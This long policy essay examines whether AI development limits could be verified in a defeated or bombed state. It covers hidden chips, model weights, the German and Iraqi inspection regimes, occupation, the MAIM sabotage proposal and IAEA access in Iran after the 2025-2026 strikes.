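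Hiding 50,000 chips in one place would be hard. Epoch AI uses satellite images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and other outside evidence to estimate what is inside the Horinger site, which is less than twice that size. The state could hide the chips more easily by spreading them out. Ten sites of 5,000 chips would each draw about 7.5 megawatts, comparable to an ordinary factory, and could work together on one training run, though less efficiently. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres.

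Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. If they could account for only 95 percent of the working time of the 950,000 chips they had found, the unexplained time would equal the full-time use of another 47,500 chips. The state could then finish the secret run of 10^26 operations in about 30 days instead of 58, without hiding any more chips.

A similar gap in a nuclear programme would be less alarming. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israeli strikes began in June 2025. Five percent of that is about 22 kilograms, containing about 13 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. If inspectors lost track of 5 percent of Iran's stock, the missing uranium would be about half a bomb's worth, and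 Iran would still need to enrich it further to reach the level normally used in weapons.

The two gaps differ in how they change over time as well as in size. Thirteen kilograms of uranium-235 will still be 13 kilograms in ten years, so a small enough gap stays harmless unless the state adds to it. Chips are more like centrifuges, which keep producing for as long as they run. In a year, the 50,000 missing chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, more than it took to train Grok 4. A gap that was safe when the regime began would therefore become less safe the longer it stayed open.

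### What a chip count leaves out

A chip count is also an unreliable guide to capability, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from less computation. Scher cites research finding that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He describes clusters of that size as "effectively undetectable". An inspected state could therefore keep improving its methods in an office while its data centres sat idle, then make better use of any chips it had hidden.

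Testing ideas at scale is harder to hide. Industry engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites research showing that the benefits of several of the most important innovations change with the size of the run. A state limited to small experiments would probably progress more slowly, and some of its improvements would turn out useless. But it could read whatever foreign researchers published, and the coalition's own laboratories might do much of the testing for it.

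The limit would therefore have to become stricter over time to stay effective. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, a secret run of 10^26 operations in the third year would be equivalent to one of 4 × 10^26 in the first. Domestic rules, however, face pressure to loosen. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise that figure to 10^26 because ordinary models keep getting bigger. If a coalition loosened its own thresholds while tightening the inspected state's, it would confirm the loser's view that the rules were about power.

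Developers also improve models after training. Daley notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities from extra computation while they run, without further training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running models also depends on memory and on communication between chips. An inspectorate that measured only operations per second would miss some of that growth. To prevent that growth, the coalition would have to limit how many chips the state could use for any purpose, which would harm civilians far more than a cap on training.

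AI may also make controls on people less effective. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors could interview a few thousand engineers, but people can copy an AI system that does research as easily as any other file, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. One advantage, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

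An engineer could also rent chips in other countries with just an account and a way to pay. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Cloud companies keep detailed billing records, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as feasible for them to check who their customers are, as banks do. But a customer could divide a job among several providers, each of which would see only a small part of it. The coalition could impose reporting rules on its own companies, but it would need the cooperation of undefeated states to cover the rest. A single state friendly to the defeated country could make the count of chips unreliable if it hosted enough of them.

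Stopping new large training runs therefore looks feasible for some years, if the coalition starts with a good count of the chips, can enter the data centres and has the support of the main cloud-hosting countries. This would be harder than counting silos but easier than catching a biological weapons programme, because a frontier run needs so much equipment. Inspectors could probably keep an inspected state from training models as large as the newest ones, but perhaps not models on the scale of early 2025. Their job would get harder each year, because hidden chips would keep computing and better methods would reduce the computing needed. To stay as confident, they would have to find a larger share of the remaining chips each year. A state that made its own chips could probably defeat the count much sooner, unless inspectors also controlled its factories.

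### Models that already exist

A defeated AI power would probably have capable models before the war ended, and these are much harder to monitor than the creation of new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers it "much easier" to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Optimism about monitoring would help the paper's case for a halt on new models, but it says it is unclear how difficult it would be to monitor a model in use.

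The closest older equivalent to a set of weights is probably a seed stock, the small sample of bacteria from which a laboratory can grow more. An Iraqi official kept some after the country's biological weapons had gone, and the inspectors never found them. Seed stocks are easy to hide, and anyone with a fermenter can use them to restart a programme. Model weights are even harder to control. A model with a trillion numbers, at one byte each, fits on a storage device the size of a paperback. Copies do not die or decay, and anyone who has one can send it abroad over the internet. They can also be used immediately, whereas bacteria take weeks to grow. The 50,000 missing chips would take a year or two to train one of the largest models of 2026, but they could start running a saved copy the same day.

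Guarding stored weights would help only if the guards arrived before anyone made a copy, and a victor's guards would arrive after the war. A government that expected to lose would have weeks or months to copy its best models, and strong reason to do so, since they might be the most valuable thing it could save. Inspectors could later oversee the deletion of every known copy, but to find unknown ones they would have to search every storage device in the country, and others abroad.

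The coalition could still limit how much the state used a hidden model by confiscating most of its chips, since each running copy needs them. The state would then have fewer copies, working more slowly. This could matter a great deal if the danger came from very large numbers of AI agents, for example in cyberattacks or automated research, but it would matter much less if a single copy could help a few people design a weapon over a long period. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, so none of the six layers would cover a small group using a few dozen.

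Inspectors might also look for the model's effects, such as a burst of unusually skilled hacking, rather than for the file. But they would learn of a violation only after somebody had used the model, and they would have to work out whose model it was. A whistleblower would be more useful, because someone has to store and operate the copy, but a handful of trusted people could do both.

No method in the literature comes close to confirming that a state has given up a model it once had. This is harder to verify than the surrender of missiles or chemical munitions, and probably harder than the surrender of biological weapons, whose makers at least have to buy equipment and materials, which leaves evidence. A coalition that imposed disarmament on an AI power would have to assume that the old models had survived and keep the country's supply of chips low enough that their survival mattered less.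 These limits would restrict ordinary computing in hospitals, schools and businesses, which need the same chips, for as long as the old models remained dangerous.

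## After a war: how complete a victory imposed AI controls would need

To keep a country short of chips for that long, the coalition would need power there, and how much it had would depend on how the war ended. It could run the data centres itself if it occupied the whole territory, but if it stopped at a ceasefire, it would have to rely on the enemy government to open them.

### What an inspector gets from each ending

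*Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004) defines occupation as temporary control of a territory by another state that claims no permanent right to it. An occupier can post guards at a laboratory, read its files, question its staff without a government minder and write the laws they work under. If the war ends in a ceasefire instead, the defeated government keeps its police, its archives and its authority over the people inspectors want to question. Inspectors may still have broad formal rights, as they did in Germany and Iraq, but local officials decide how far to honour them.

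A 1944 study of Germany's disarmament, quoted in TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, concluded that inspectors struggled most to get reliable data from a government that helped to hide things. According to the study, the Allies could have overcome this "only by a complete and prolonged military occupation". Iraq is a partial counterexample, because the Iraq Survey Group's search under occupation added little to what IAEA inspectors had already reported about the nuclear programme.

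Victors often have good reasons to stop short of occupation. Tanner explains in the UNIDIR study that the German army was still combat-ready in November 1918 and that Germany still controlled the factories of the Ruhr. The Allies would have suffered heavy losses occupying the country, and they wanted to end the war quickly because they feared that revolution would spread from Germany to its neighbours. In 1991 a full occupation of Iraq would have exceeded the UN's mandate and alarmed other Arab states, and the White House worried that Iraq might break apart. In both cases the victors used inspections as a less demanding substitute for occupation. Governments that make this choice are also likely to be reluctant to commit many resources to enforcing the inspections.

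### How the victors stopped enforcing

Comparing the German and Iraqi inspection regimes, Keiger argues that incomplete defeat undermined both settlements, and that quarrels among the victors, which both governments exploited, made this worse. Inspectors without adequate intelligence of their own could not make up for it. Each regime lasted barely seven years, and a second war followed in both cases. In *Enforcing arms limits*, Keiger and Alexander (2006) add that the winners gave remarkably little thought to ceasefire terms while they were still fighting.

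The similar lifespans are probably a coincidence, because the regimes ended in opposite ways. The Control Commission left during reconciliation, whereas UNSCOM left just before an air campaign. The second wars also began differently, since Germany rearmed and started one in 1939, but in 2003 the enforcers attacked Iraq over weapons it no longer had. Keiger's point about quarrelling victors fits both cases better, since each coalition came to disagree about what the inspections were for.

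France wanted inspections to help contain Germany for as long as possible, while Britain wanted to bring its troops home and readmit Germany to normal diplomacy. The Control Commission decided by majority vote. France had four of the nine votes, Britain had two, and Italy, Belgium and Japan had one each. British officers came to resent this. In 1923 the Allied ambassadors who oversaw the Commission required its decisions to be unanimous, which gave Britain a veto, and the Commission's work slowed considerably.

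The Ruhr occupation, also in 1923, worsened the division. Britain had long opposed seizing territory to enforce the treaty, because it suspected France of trying to cripple Germany. Tanner says the occupation suspended verification for almost two years, though other accounts describe a shorter stoppage.

France also became less able to act alone. Keiger notes that its standing army shrank from 712,000 soldiers in 1921 to 422,000 in 1929. By the time of the Locarno treaties, the Allies had a new relationship with Germany to protect, and Brigadier J. H. Morgan, a British member of the Commission, claimed that they had withdrawn the inspectors to secure it. The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that effectively ended the Versailles limits on the German fleet.

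In Iraq the trouble came from how the Security Council had tied sanctions to disarmament. The export ban would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Because the sanctions had no end date, any one of the five permanent members could keep them in place by refusing to lift them, which MERIP (1995), a Middle East research organisation, called a "reverse veto". The resolutions were also vague enough for some members to argue that Iraq had to treat its population better before it got relief.

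The United States and Britain could therefore prolong the sanctions on their own, but they could not get the Council to approve force if Russia, France or China objected. Neither side could change the other's position, and Iraq had less and less reason to believe that cooperation would bring relief from sanctions.

The Council's punishments became weaker. In November 1997 Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave, and the commission temporarily withdrew most of its other staff, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*. The Council had just banned travel by Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. It never implemented the ban and lifted it the following May, Diamond reports in *UN Security Council Sets Terms For 'Closing' Nuclear File on Iraq*. By then Iraq had been cooperating better, and the Council had set terms for ending the nuclear investigation by the end of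 July. Russia then split the Council by proposing a resolution stating that Iraq had met its nuclear obligations, according to the Deseret News' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998).

When Iraq stopped new inspections that August, the Council suspended its regular reviews of sanctions. This was meant as a penalty, but it also removed Iraq's main route to relief. Iraq ended all cooperation on 31 October, then promised full cooperation again on 14 November under threat of attack. By then, the United States and Britain were openly supporting the overthrow of Saddam's government, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. An inspected government has little to gain from compliance if the states enforcing the terms want to remove it anyway.

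The inspectorates reported on Iraq's promise on 15 December. The IAEA said it had received enough cooperation to do its work, while UNSCOM said Iraq had not cooperated fully. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, recounts that Washington and London, anticipating a negative report, had ordered their forces two days earlier to attack on the 16th. Butler insisted that his findings were honest and not written to suit the United States. The Council was discussing the reports when it learned that the attack had begun. Over four days, American and British forces fired more than 425 cruise missiles and dropped about 600 bombs, according to CBW Events' *December 2018 selections* (2018), a chronology of chemical and biological weapons events. The strikes were meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, but UNSCOM inspectors never worked there again.

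In 1999, a panel of experts warned that the assessments inspectors worked from would become unreliable if inspectors stayed out of Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Chronology of UN Inspections*. Even if Iraq changed nothing in their absence, inspectors returning years later could not be sure of that, because they had lost continuity of knowledge.

The Council took a year to agree on a replacement. Under Resolution 1284, of 17 December 1999, the Council would consider suspending sanctions once Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" with UNMOVIC for 120 days. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999) shows how little the members agreed on the text. China's ambassador doubted that Iraq would comply if it saw no prospect of relief, and Malaysia's ambassador thought the conditions for suspension were too vague.

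The suspension would also last only 120 days at a time, and each renewal needed a positive vote, so one permanent member could end the relief as easily as it could have blocked it. The French foreign minister feared that some countries would "keep on forever saying that the cooperation hasn't taken place", as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). Iraq rejected the resolution the next day, calling the suspension a trick, and did not admit UNMOVIC's inspectors until the United States was openly preparing to invade.

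A coalition imposing limits on AI would have to decide whether they continue or lapse by default. If they continue until every member agrees to end them, the member most hostile to the inspected state can prolong them indefinitely, and that state may give up on earning relief. If they lapse unless every member agrees to renew them, the member most sympathetic to the inspected state can end them. A compromise would be to attach a fixed reward to each verifiable step, such as a set number of chips for each audited data centre, with no further vote. That would work only if the members could agree on the steps at the start, soon after the war.

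### Why the controls of 1945 did better

After the Second World War the victors occupied all of Germany and Japan, and neither country threatened them again. But occupations often fail. Edelstein examined 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and judged 13 to be failures, four mixed and seven successes. Six of the seven successes date from around the end of the Second World War. The American occupation of Haiti failed even though it lasted from 1915 to 1934. Edelstein counts an occupation as successful if it secured the occupier's long-term interests at a worthwhile cost, which isn't the same as disarming a country, and he acknowledges that the judgments are subjective. Still, the record suggests that occupation alone doesn't explain the results in Germany and Japan.

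Another explanation is that people accept occupation when they need help to recover. In Edelstein's data, five of the seven occupations in which the population wanted such help succeeded, and 11 of the 13 in which it needed none failed. He contrasts Japan, which the war had devastated, with Korea, which had suffered relatively little damage and wanted independence from everyone. American occupiers won considerable support in Japan but little in Korea. But most of the successes happened in the same few years, when several of these countries also faced a common threat from the Soviet Union, and seven successes are too few to separate the two causes.

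Better evidence that a foreign threat makes people more willing to accept occupiers comes from comparing two places under the same occupation. John McCloy, who headed the American administration in West Germany from 1949, recalled that Berliners, surrounded by Soviet forces, thought the Americans "could do no wrong", while people in the American zone further west were more likely to criticise them. Japan's prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, disliked some of the occupiers' reforms but was grateful to them for keeping Soviet troops out.

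Fear of the Soviet Union cannot explain the first months, though, when many Americans still hoped to cooperate with Moscow. Willard-Foster (2009) argues in *Planning the Peace and Enforcing the Surrender* that scholars who admire these occupations often overlook how prominent the threat of American force was at the start. Most plausibly, then, crushing defeat and the threat of violence stopped early resistance, and shared fear, economic recovery and alliance later gave the losers reasons not to resume it.

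Alliances between victors and defeated states also changed the controls. Tanner describes the limits West Germany accepted from its new allies in 1954 as a way for a defeated state to gradually regain its sovereignty, and thinks they mattered more politically than militarily. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria blatantly broke the limits in their 1947 peace treaties because Moscow, one of the victors, was preparing for war against Yugoslavia. The controls of 1945 therefore did better partly because the victors dropped or ignored the ones that no longer suited them.

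The victors of 1945 fell out far more seriously than Britain and France had in the 1920s, yet Germany did not start another war of revenge, which complicates Keiger's explanation. Each occupying power ran its own zone of Germany and could enforce the rules there without the others' agreement, unlike members of the Control Commission or the Security Council. Quarrels among victors seem to do the most damage when inspectors depend on joint decisions.

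### An AI power under occupation

The closest precedent for occupying an AI power is probably the Allied Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), a law on German science issued by the four occupying powers. It banned all military research, as well as applied research on listed subjects including nuclear physics and aerodynamics. Research on other listed subjects needed written permission from the commander of the occupation zone. Every laboratory needed authorisation, had to submit regular reports and had to accept inspection. All research and technical staff had to register, and violations could be punished by death.

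The law did allow basic research, unless it required installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for military work. The United States adopted the same rule for atomic research in Japan. An AI regime could similarly allow small experiments but ban the very large chip clusters that frontier training needs.

The table compares an occupied AI power with one that has lost a war but kept its government. Both are hypothetical, and the entries are inferences from the German and Iraqi cases.

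| What the coalition needs | Occupied state | Defeated state that keeps its government |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Its troops guard them and its engineers decide what runs | Local operators run them, and inspectors visit or install monitors |
| Chips | It counts them and removes or stores the surplus | The government declares them, and inspectors search for the rest |
| Staff | It registers, licenses and questions them directly | The government employs them and can intimidate them |
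| Logs and purchase records | It seizes whatever survived the fighting | The government chooses what to hand over |
| Punishment | Its own courts and police | Local courts, then sanctions or renewed strikes |

An occupier would have every advantage that the Control Commission and UNSCOM lacked, including its own intelligence services in the country. It would still need local engineers to keep hospitals and banks running, and some of them would know where colleagues had hidden chips or copies of models. Registering the engineers would be easy. CIA's *Research Establishments* describes a complete set of the reports that German institutes in the American zone filed between 1946 and 1948, so the paperwork at least worked. But registration would not ensure that every engineer in an occupied country told the truth.

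The occupiers might also compete for what they found, as the Allies did in Germany after the Second World War. *Science as Reparations* (1948), by Julius Edelstein, who had advised the US Secretary of State on reparations, describes how teams of Allied experts followed the advancing armies to seize technical papers, and how the Americans copied every German patent. The Allies never agreed who should finally have this knowledge, and in 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the United States of taking ten billion dollars' worth of it. Britain and the United States also competed with the Soviet Union to recruit German scientists, often after only a casual look at their Nazi records, and this undermined the original aim of demilitarising German science.

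Captured model weights could cause a worse scramble, since each coalition member could copy them in hours and use them immediately. The coalition would need to agree before the war ended whether to destroy the weights or guard them jointly. Otherwise, an occupation meant to stop a dangerous model from spreading could spread it to several coalition members.

Holding the country would probably take a large force and several years. David Edelstein puts the initial occupation force in Japan at 450,000 troops, and the occupation lasted almost seven years. He argues that occupations usually need to be long to succeed, but that long ones provoke nationalist resistance and tire the occupier. *#Reviewing Architects of Occupation*, a Strategy Bridge review of a book on Japan, reports the view that the Japanese approach can work only after a total war has left a devastated nation willing to cooperate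 in its own reconstruction. A coalition that mainly wanted to seize data centres might not have fought a war on that scale.

### A beaten AI power that keeps its government

After a ceasefire, the coalition would need the defeated government to act against its own laboratories. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum, 2015), a dissertation on why some states win a war and then lose the occupation, explains this partly by how much the local elite stands to lose by complying. The elite of an AI power could lose a lot. The country's leading AI companies may employ its best-paid workers and support its stock market, and its generals may consider advanced models essential to defence. A government that had just lost a war would be weak at home and might not survive closing those companies, even if it sincerely wanted to comply.

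The rules would also go out of date quickly. An occupying commander can amend a list of banned work by decree, but a coalition working through a ceasefire agreement would have to agree on every change and then force the inspected state to accept it. The Security Council took a year to agree on Resolution 1284, and developers can change how they train models several times in a year.

Seven years would probably be too short as well. Suppose the coalition banned training runs above 10^26 operations. On the assumptions used earlier for the missing chips, a run of that size would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. Suppose also that better methods halve the computation needed for the same ability every year. After seven years, the number of chips that could produce an equally capable model in three months would be:

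32,000 ÷ 2^7 = 250

These 250 chips would draw about 350 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket, so inspectors would be looking for a room instead of an industrial site. The yearly halving is an assumption, and progress could slow or stop. By then other countries might also have better defences against a model of that ability, in which case the coalition could drop the limit. But if the model were still dangerous, the hardest years of enforcement would come just when the earlier coalitions had given up.

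The coalition might keep its resolve for longer if rapid progress in AI kept the danger in the news. France is a discouraging precedent, because it cut its army by about 40 percent in eight years even though it never stopped fearing Germany. Governments would have to fund the inspectors in every budget, and the danger they prevent is hard to see, especially when inspections are working.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

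The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. No enemy has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. A government facing occupation would have little to lose by threatening to use its arsenal, so an attacker would have to believe the threat was a bluff to press on. A coalition unwilling to take that risk would end the war with the enemy government still in power, the outcome that gives inspectors the least access.

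Nuclear weapons would also weaken a ceasefire regime. Neither Germany nor Iraq could strike back with anything comparable when a coalition threatened to march in or resume bombing. Such threats would be much less credible against a state that could destroy cities in return. A coalition that disagreed about bombing Iraq would find it even harder to agree to bomb a nuclear power.

The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, but neither nuclear state had to admit foreign inspectors, because the victors could not reach their homelands. The nearest exception came after the Soviet collapse, when Russia let Americans check how it was spending US money to dismantle missiles. Russia had agreed to this and was being paid, so the arrangement was closer to a purchase than to a victor's terms. A nuclear-armed AI power that had lost a limited war might accept some checks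 in return for trade or an end to the fighting, but it would be strong enough to demand similar checks on the other side.

A few routes to occupation remain. South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have AI industries and no nuclear weapons, but all three have close security ties to the United States, so an attacker would risk war with a nuclear power. A nuclear state could also break apart, and its new rulers might invite foreigners in. A coalition might also try to destroy an arsenal before it could be used. Advanced AI could conceivably help by finding submarines and mobile launchers, but a government that feared this would have reason to put its weapons on higher alert or use them first.

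## After a preventive campaign: what strikes do to later inspection

A coalition afraid to invade a nuclear-armed AI power might attack its data centres instead, hoping to stop a dangerous model. Such a campaign would leave the government in charge and most of its engineers alive. Afterwards, the attackers would want inspectors to find out what the strikes had missed, but they would have far less power than an occupying army to get them in. Nobody has waged such a campaign against AI. The nearest evidence comes from Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025 and again in 2026.

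### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the leading AI powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, or endanger them if it lost control, so rivals would have reason to disable the project early. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side feared nuclear retaliation.

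They describe a series of escalating attacks, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model's weights or hackers spoil a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally attacks or threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think a state could not easily protect its data centres, since burying a large one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to agree not to defend data centres against such attacks, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and to build them far from cities.

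Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. A government that wants its rivals to spare its commercial data centres has a reason to show them that nothing dangerous is running there. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect the sites and report only their conclusions. In principle, the arrangement is reciprocal because each side can threaten the other's data centres. If only one side could carry out its threat, the result would be close to victor-imposed verification, even though neither side had defeated the other.

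The threat can work only if each side knows roughly how close the other is to superintelligence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they would. Chips and data centres are visible but can mislead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than rival American models. Spies might also miss progress that came too fast or was spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying on a rival's laboratory can provoke a crisis, especially since the same spies could steal its methods. A government that misread the evidence might bomb a harmless cloud-computing project or ignore a real breakthrough. If both governments knew this, each might be tempted to strike first.

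Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND point out that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on. David Abecassis argues that AI could begin improving itself so quickly that rivals would have only days or weeks to respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the American and Chinese programmes are probably only months apart.

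In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these critics that September, without Schmidt and Wang. They agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this problem comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They say most projections give rivals months or years to react once AI research becomes fully automated, when a lead of months could grow quickly. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines, since no state has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. They reply to Rehman that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead, because rising sabotage would slow it down, reveal its intentions and force it to spend money on protection.

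That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time. It gives less support to the claim that threats lead to inspections, which rests mostly on an argument about incentives. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a test of that claim by describing MAIM as "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". American planes had bombed Iran three months before they wrote this, and inspectors had not seen the bombed sites since.

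### Data centres as military targets

In September 2026 American and Chinese commentators argued openly about bombing data centres. They were responding to a report on superpowers and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the report as a call to consider attacking Chinese data centres, but it is unclear whether Stokes wrote this in the report or said it at an online event on 4 September. The Taiwanese news item *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (蕃新聞, 2026) reports that Stokes said at the event that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures, and that he acknowledged such measures could lead to all-out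 war.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, replied that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets in the United States. Hu has no official role and said he wanted to deter an attack, not start a war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless. None of the three was discussing inspections, but a country that had just retaliated against American territory would be unlikely to admit American inspectors.

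In March 2026, Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens of further targets run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

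These attacks suggest how the target of a strike might retaliate, but they are not evidence that strikes can halt an AI programme, because the buildings were commercial and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training a model. American companies have data centres in many countries, some within range of a much weaker enemy's drones. A coalition that bombed a rival's data centres to gain an advantage would have to protect its own, and those of the countries that host them, before it could dictate terms.

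### What happened to inspections in Iran

Iran was heavily inspected before the first attack. IAEA inspectors had been making hundreds of visits a year, totaling more than 1,000 person-days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* But their knowledge already had gaps. Iran cut back its cooperation in February 2021 and removed much of the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) reported that, as a result, it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made.

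On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty that gives inspectors their rights. That day Iran told the agency it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to a visit. Israel attacked the next day, and the agency cancelled the visit. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

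The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and in September the agency and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how visits would resume. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium.

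By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged Iranian nuclear site at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but they had visited none of the bombed sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) quotes Iran as saying that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while attacks remained possible. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, answered that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

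Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February, and technical discussions were due to begin the following week. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its work there for a second time. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April.

On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war, Masoud Pezeshkian in Tehran and Donald Trump at Versailles. Its terms were very different from those of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the United States pledged to end all its sanctions and allow Iranian oil sales, and that the memorandum promised a fund to rebuild Iran. Iran repeated that it would never acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides left uranium enrichment to a final agreement, which they aimed to reach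 within 60 days. American critics in both parties called the memorandum a win for Iran.

Within a week, the IAEA and Iran disagreed about whether Iran had accepted inspections. The memorandum said that Iran's enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision, and inspectors could hardly supervise that without seeing the uranium. On 24 June Grossi said that inspections "will indeed take place" and that only dates and procedures remained. The same day, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities and nuclear materials" before a final agreement. Both could cite the text, because it gave the IAEA a supervisory role but left the main nuclear questions for later. The truce broke down at the end of June, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated.

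Iran did not let inspectors into any of its nuclear sites in the three months before the IAEA board's September meeting, according to a joint Western statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026). On 9 September the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It had repeatedly postponed this step since finding Iran in breach fifteen months earlier. The Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any measure there (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A similar report in 2006 led to a series of sanctions.

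At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By 13 November the agency was asking for less, and its new report urged "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only Bushehr, a power plant whose reactor was undamaged.

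The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be working in June 2025, but the attackers now know less than before about the uranium those plants had already produced. The IAEA estimates that Iran had enriched 440.9 kilograms to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, and the agency calculated the rest partly from the plants' past operating records. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the figure since the bombing. Shafaq News reports an IAEA estimate that the whole stockpile, if enriched further, would be enough for about ten weapons.

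### Why bombing did not bring the inspectors back

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, blames the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge. In his September speech, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), he said that the war had caused the loss and that Iran was not responsible for it. He also said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" and that the agency had stopped inspections first, by withdrawing its staff. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents access and that inspectors have long been ready to return.

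Iran's argument is convincing for the weeks when bombs were falling. It is weaker for the autumn of 2025, when inspectors worked safely at undamaged sites while Iran kept them away from the others. Pezeshkian weakened it further in September 2026 when he said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, because rubble and unexploded bombs would be just as dangerous after an agreement. Iran's fear of another attack was reasonable, however, because it had been attacked in February during negotiations.

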